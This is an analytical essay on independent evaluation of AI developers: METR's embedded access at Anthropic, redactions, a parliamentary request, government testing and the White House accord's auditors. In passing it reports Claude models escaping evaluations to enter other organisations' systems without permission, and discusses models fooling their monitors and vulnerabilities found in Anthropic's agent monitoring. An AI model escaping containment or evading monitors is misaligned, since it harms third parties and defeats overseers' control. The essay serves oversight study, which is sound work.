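METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 shows how an evaluator can handle redactions well. In a comment, METR's Lucas Sato listed the redactions, which covered details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's written reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato added that none of them affected METR's conclusions. Readers still had to take METR's word for that, but they knew what kind of material was missing and could judge whether it was likely to matter.

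Outside evaluation is much more valuable when the evaluator can publish an unwelcome verdict. In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about automated research, in which AI models build better models. It found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk.

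METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that Anthropic later also shared an internal review of the report, some results of its monitoring for signs of faster research, and the survey questions. METR had already seen five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version. The criticism may well have prompted Anthropic to share the extra material, though it might have done so anyway. Either way, outsiders learned that the public argument had been weak, which Anthropic had little reason to tell them itself.

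Contracts can also make an evaluation look more thorough than it was. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope, finds no problem within it and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. An evaluator that wants to be hired again has little reason to correct them.

Even a willing evaluator may lack good methods. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. METR said the practices in its 2025 pilot review of Anthropic would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. A clean report from a contracted evaluator is therefore better evidence against honest mistakes by the developer than against deliberate deception.

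### Embedded assessors

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator whose staff work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving METR this kind of access. It said that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so outside evaluators would examine the unpublished material and publish their reasoning.

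*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report that quotes the announcement, describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, and it can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

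Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. METR's position is weaker than theirs, because it is there by invitation, while bank examiners have legal powers and the bank can't ask them to leave.

METR published the first large result on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment behind it began on August 12, lasted eleven weeks and took the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time METR staff. The staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

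METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and it guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

Readers could see little of the evidence behind those numbers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and that it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redaction categories Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier were much narrower, but the work began two months before that announcement, so an older agreement may have covered it. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't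 discuss.

The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous, and another competent team might have reached a different number from the same material. METR wrote that much of what Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together.

METR's access still revealed something that outsiders could not have found. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". That wording was defensible, but it hid how close to 2 Anthropic thought the speed-up was. Its private central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from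 the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A company is unlikely to volunteer a doubt like that about its own safety report, so METR's freedom to publish it is the best evidence so far that embedding can work.

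Soon afterwards, a British parliamentary committee tried to check METR's work when its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for the full report on November 27. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), refused on December 4, writing that the missing material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this made it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that even good reasons for not publishing material don't justify withholding it from a committee that can read it in confidence.

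Byrne's argument is hard to answer on White's grounds, because a confidential copy would not directly help a rival. But a committee might leak, and it would probably need technical advisers to understand the evidence.

OpenAI has adopted a similar system. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in mid-November 2026, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. With four assessors, one may catch what another misses, but only where their scopes overlap. If each examines a different subject, only one organization checks each subject.

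AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, offers a standard for judging these arrangements. The signatories want:

- evaluators that no developer owns, that do no other significant business with it, and whose pay doesn't depend on what they find
- several evaluators at each company, who can say where they disagree
- publication of methods, findings and terms of access, with redaction only for critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property
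- protection from lawsuits and loss of funding after an unflattering report
- the same access as the developer's own senior risk assessors

METR's position at Anthropic does well on payment. The October terms give METR good access on paper, although it had less for its November assessment. The redactions are the weakest point. Anthropic could argue that they protected its intellectual property, but when a developer removes most of the best evidence, readers are left with little besides the verdict. Protection from retaliation is also uncertain, because a developer can retaliate without suing, by no longer inviting the assessor.

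Some of the signatories work for METR, Transluce or SecureBio (another evaluator that Anthropic uses), and these organizations gain work and influence from embedding. But their letter also cautions against relying on them too much, describing embedded evaluation as a complement to public transparency, not a replacement for it.

### Government testers and the White House

Governments can make demands of developers that nonprofits can't, and state and European laws already require some confidential reports. The federal pre-release review is voluntary and, according to PPC Land, applies to what the June 2026 order calls "covered frontier models". Because the government hasn't published its framework for the reviews, outsiders can't compare what officials ask for with what developers provide.

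Government testers don't depend on a developer for income, and some can draw on classified weapons knowledge that a developer shouldn't have. But a government has its own interests, and its testers may not be free to report findings that conflict with them.

This became a practical concern in November 2026. The federal testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is an independent division of the Commerce Department. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story that relies on unnamed sources, reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story gives readers reason to ask who sees the centre's findings first and whether that person can hold them back, though it doesn't establish that anyone changed a test result.

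Political pressure could distort results in either direction. A White House that wants optimism about AI might prefer a reassuring report, while an administration that is fighting Anthropic in court might prefer an alarming one about the company. Informal reporting makes either kind of distortion harder to detect because it may leave no record of who asked for what.

If two governments tested the same model separately, political pressure on one of them would be easier to spot, provided that both could publish at least their overall findings. Britain's AI Security Institute also works with Anthropic on its models, as White's letter notes.

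### The White House accord's auditors

The six companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 promised four layers of control over their most capable models. Under the terms Mascellino sets out, each company should have internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and an internal team that checks whether those controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. An independent committee of the company's board should receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company fixes any problems.

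The auditor's findings therefore go to the board. None of the four layers requires anyone to show them to the public or the government. Shareholders might benefit from a better-informed board, but people outside the company would learn of a bad finding only if the company or the auditor chose to reveal it and the contract allowed it.

The companies had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports the dates that they then agreed with the government's AI task force:

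| By | Each company is to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of the board meet and check that the company is keeping its commitments |

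The roadmap is the only item that a company clearly has to make public. Oddly, the auditors arrive a month before the standards they would presumably use to judge the controls, and they have no deadline for finishing. If each company writes its own minimum standards, a good audit could confirm that a company meets an undemanding standard.

The accord also has no penalties. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump told reporters that it was morally binding. A company that misses a deadline would face some embarrassment and perhaps worse relations with the White House.

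Some of the sharpest criticism of the accord comes from people who sell audits. Desai, whose firm Schellman provides AI assurance, says it doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, and reports that state what the auditor left out. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from the same trade, argues that such rules would protect the public and keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

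Both authors would probably gain business from stricter rules, because accredited firms would face less competition from cheap auditors, but their point about undercutting still holds. If companies may choose any auditor, some will choose the quickest and least inquisitive one, and a customer who sees only the word "audited" can't tell a lax audit from a thorough one.

Two weeks before the accord, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". These include standards for measurement, a way to tell relevant outsiders about failed checks, and a requirement to fix what the testers find. The accord makes each company's own board responsible for ensuring that problems get fixed. It leaves measurement standards and the reporting of failed checks largely to the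 companies, which also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

### Models that only the developer uses

Outsiders can't run a model that the developer hasn't released. Anthropic's August risk report covered an unreleased model, and the public could learn about that model only from Anthropic or from someone Anthropic had given access.

Charnock and colleagues focus on models that do privileged work inside a company, such as writing training code, producing training data or evaluating other models. Their definition includes released models that staff also use for this work. Outsiders can test those models but can't see which internal systems the models can reach or how closely anyone supervises them. A faulty or hijacked model in this role could skew safety research or introduce flaws into its successor.

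Outsiders sometimes learn about an internal model because it escapes its test environment. Mascellino notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from evaluations and got into other organizations' systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta have disclosed similar incidents. Outsiders have some chance of noticing such failures because they affect other people's computers, but almost no chance of noticing a model that quietly damages research inside the company.

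Charnock and colleagues propose that developers answer questions on four subjects:

| Subject | Examples of what developers should disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to released ones; scores on a few public tests of AI research skill; the share of computing for running models that goes to internal ones |
| Use | The tasks the models do; how long they work without a person steering them; how many changes to training systems a human expert reviews |
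| Safeguards | What monitoring exists; whether the developer has tried to make a model fool its monitors; scores on tests for misalignment |
| Governance | Which uses are forbidden; roughly how many staff have access; what happens after worrying behaviour |

Full public disclosure could expose a company's research plans or help someone evade its monitoring. News that a developer had moved much of its computing power to internal models could also push rivals to do the same. Charnock and colleagues would therefore give the details only to regulators and trusted evaluators. In public, a developer could describe its use of computing power in relative terms, or announce a new model family a little later than it tells auditors. It could report test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. The scores may become less useful, because the best models are already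 close to the maximum on some of these tests.

With inside access, outside evaluators can find problems that no number of tests on a released model would reveal. Charnock and colleagues report, for example, that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

METR's November assessment used many of the kinds of evidence that Charnock and colleagues list, and it came close to the arrangement they recommend, with a public summary and private details. The summary was informative, but the public could not test it, so a proposal like theirs works only as well as the trusted outsider does. Publishing a few of the underlying figures in relative terms would let other researchers check at least the direction of the result.

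### A developer that swaps publication for an assessor

Suppose a developer used to publish the results of 20 safety tests with each new model. For its latest model it publishes none of them, and states only that the model is below its threshold for dangerous abilities. It has, however, admitted an embedded assessor who can see all 20 results and may publish conclusions. The public, a regulator and a rival developer could each still verify some things:

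| Question | Public | Regulator | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer run the tests? | Only on the assessor's word | Yes, if it can demand the records | Only on the assessor's word |
| How does the released model behave? | Yes, by testing it | Yes | Yes, with more computing power |
| What can the model do without its filters? | No | Only if its testers get a special version | No |
| Did the results get worse since the last model? | Only on public tests, while both models are available | Yes, if it has both sets of records | Same as the public |
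| Were the tests any good? | No, beyond what the assessor reveals | Yes, if it has the experts | No, beyond what the assessor reveals |

The public loses most of its ability to argue with the developer. A researcher who suspected that one of the 20 tests was too easy could previously have explained why, but now only the assessor can.

When a developer stops publishing safety work, a rival loses methods and mistakes it could have learned from. The rival may get some of this back indirectly if the same assessor works for both companies, as METR does for Anthropic and OpenAI. An assessor that has seen good monitoring at one developer will know what to look for at another, even if it can't explain why it is asking. But if the assessor doesn't know to look for a problem, it will miss that problem at both companies.

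A regulator could lose the least when developers publish less, but that depends on its powers and staff. A regulator that receives only quarterly summaries and has nobody who can tell whether a test was any good may be no better off than the public.

How much the assessor's presence should reassure people depends on whether it would find a problem and whether it would tell them. Suppose the public thinks there is a 30% chance that the developer is hiding a serious problem. Months pass, and the assessor reports none. Assuming that it never raises a false alarm, the remaining chance would be:

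| Arrangement | Chance it finds the problem | Chance the public then hears | Remaining chance of a hidden problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide access, free to publish | 70% | 90% | 14% |
| Narrow scope, free to publish | 30% | 90% | 24% |
| Wide access, reports only to the board | 70% | 10% | 28% |

The assessor in the last row is as good at finding problems as the one in the first, but its silence barely changes what the public should believe. An auditor under the White House accord could easily be in that position. The board would learn a great deal from the audit, and the company might become safer as a result, but outsiders would have little evidence that it had.

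### When a confidential check can replace publication

A confidential check can replace publication when the question is specific and has a short answer, such as whether a developer ran the tests it promised. The checker must be able to see the original records, must not depend on the developer's goodwill, and must be free to report publicly that the answer is no. Announcing the question and the deadline beforehand also helps, because outsiders will notice if no answer comes.

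One confidential checker is a poor substitute for publication on broader judgements, such as how fast AI is speeding up research or whether a model is safe enough. Competent people can disagree about the same evidence, as METR's ranges suggest, and outsiders can't weigh that disagreement if only one team has examined it. They have to trust the assessor instead of the developer, which may still be an improvement because the assessor has less to gain from a favourable answer.

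A second confidential reader, such as another evaluator, a foreign government's testers or a parliamentary committee with expert advisers, reduces the problem without revealing anything to rivals. Byrne has asked for roughly this, and Anthropic's response will give some indication of whether its redactions are meant only to keep secrets from competitors.

Keeping the evidence also makes later checks possible. Researchers were able to expose the unpublished antidepressant trials years afterwards because the regulator had the files. If developers had to preserve what their assessors saw, and release it once it was too old to help a rival or an attacker, outsiders could eventually check the assessors' judgement. AI research moves so quickly that much of today's commercially sensitive material might be safe to publish within a few years.

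No private arrangement replaces publication for people who want to learn from the work. For example, an assessor can confirm that a developer's monitoring is good, but a one-line verdict doesn't give other developers enough detail to copy it.
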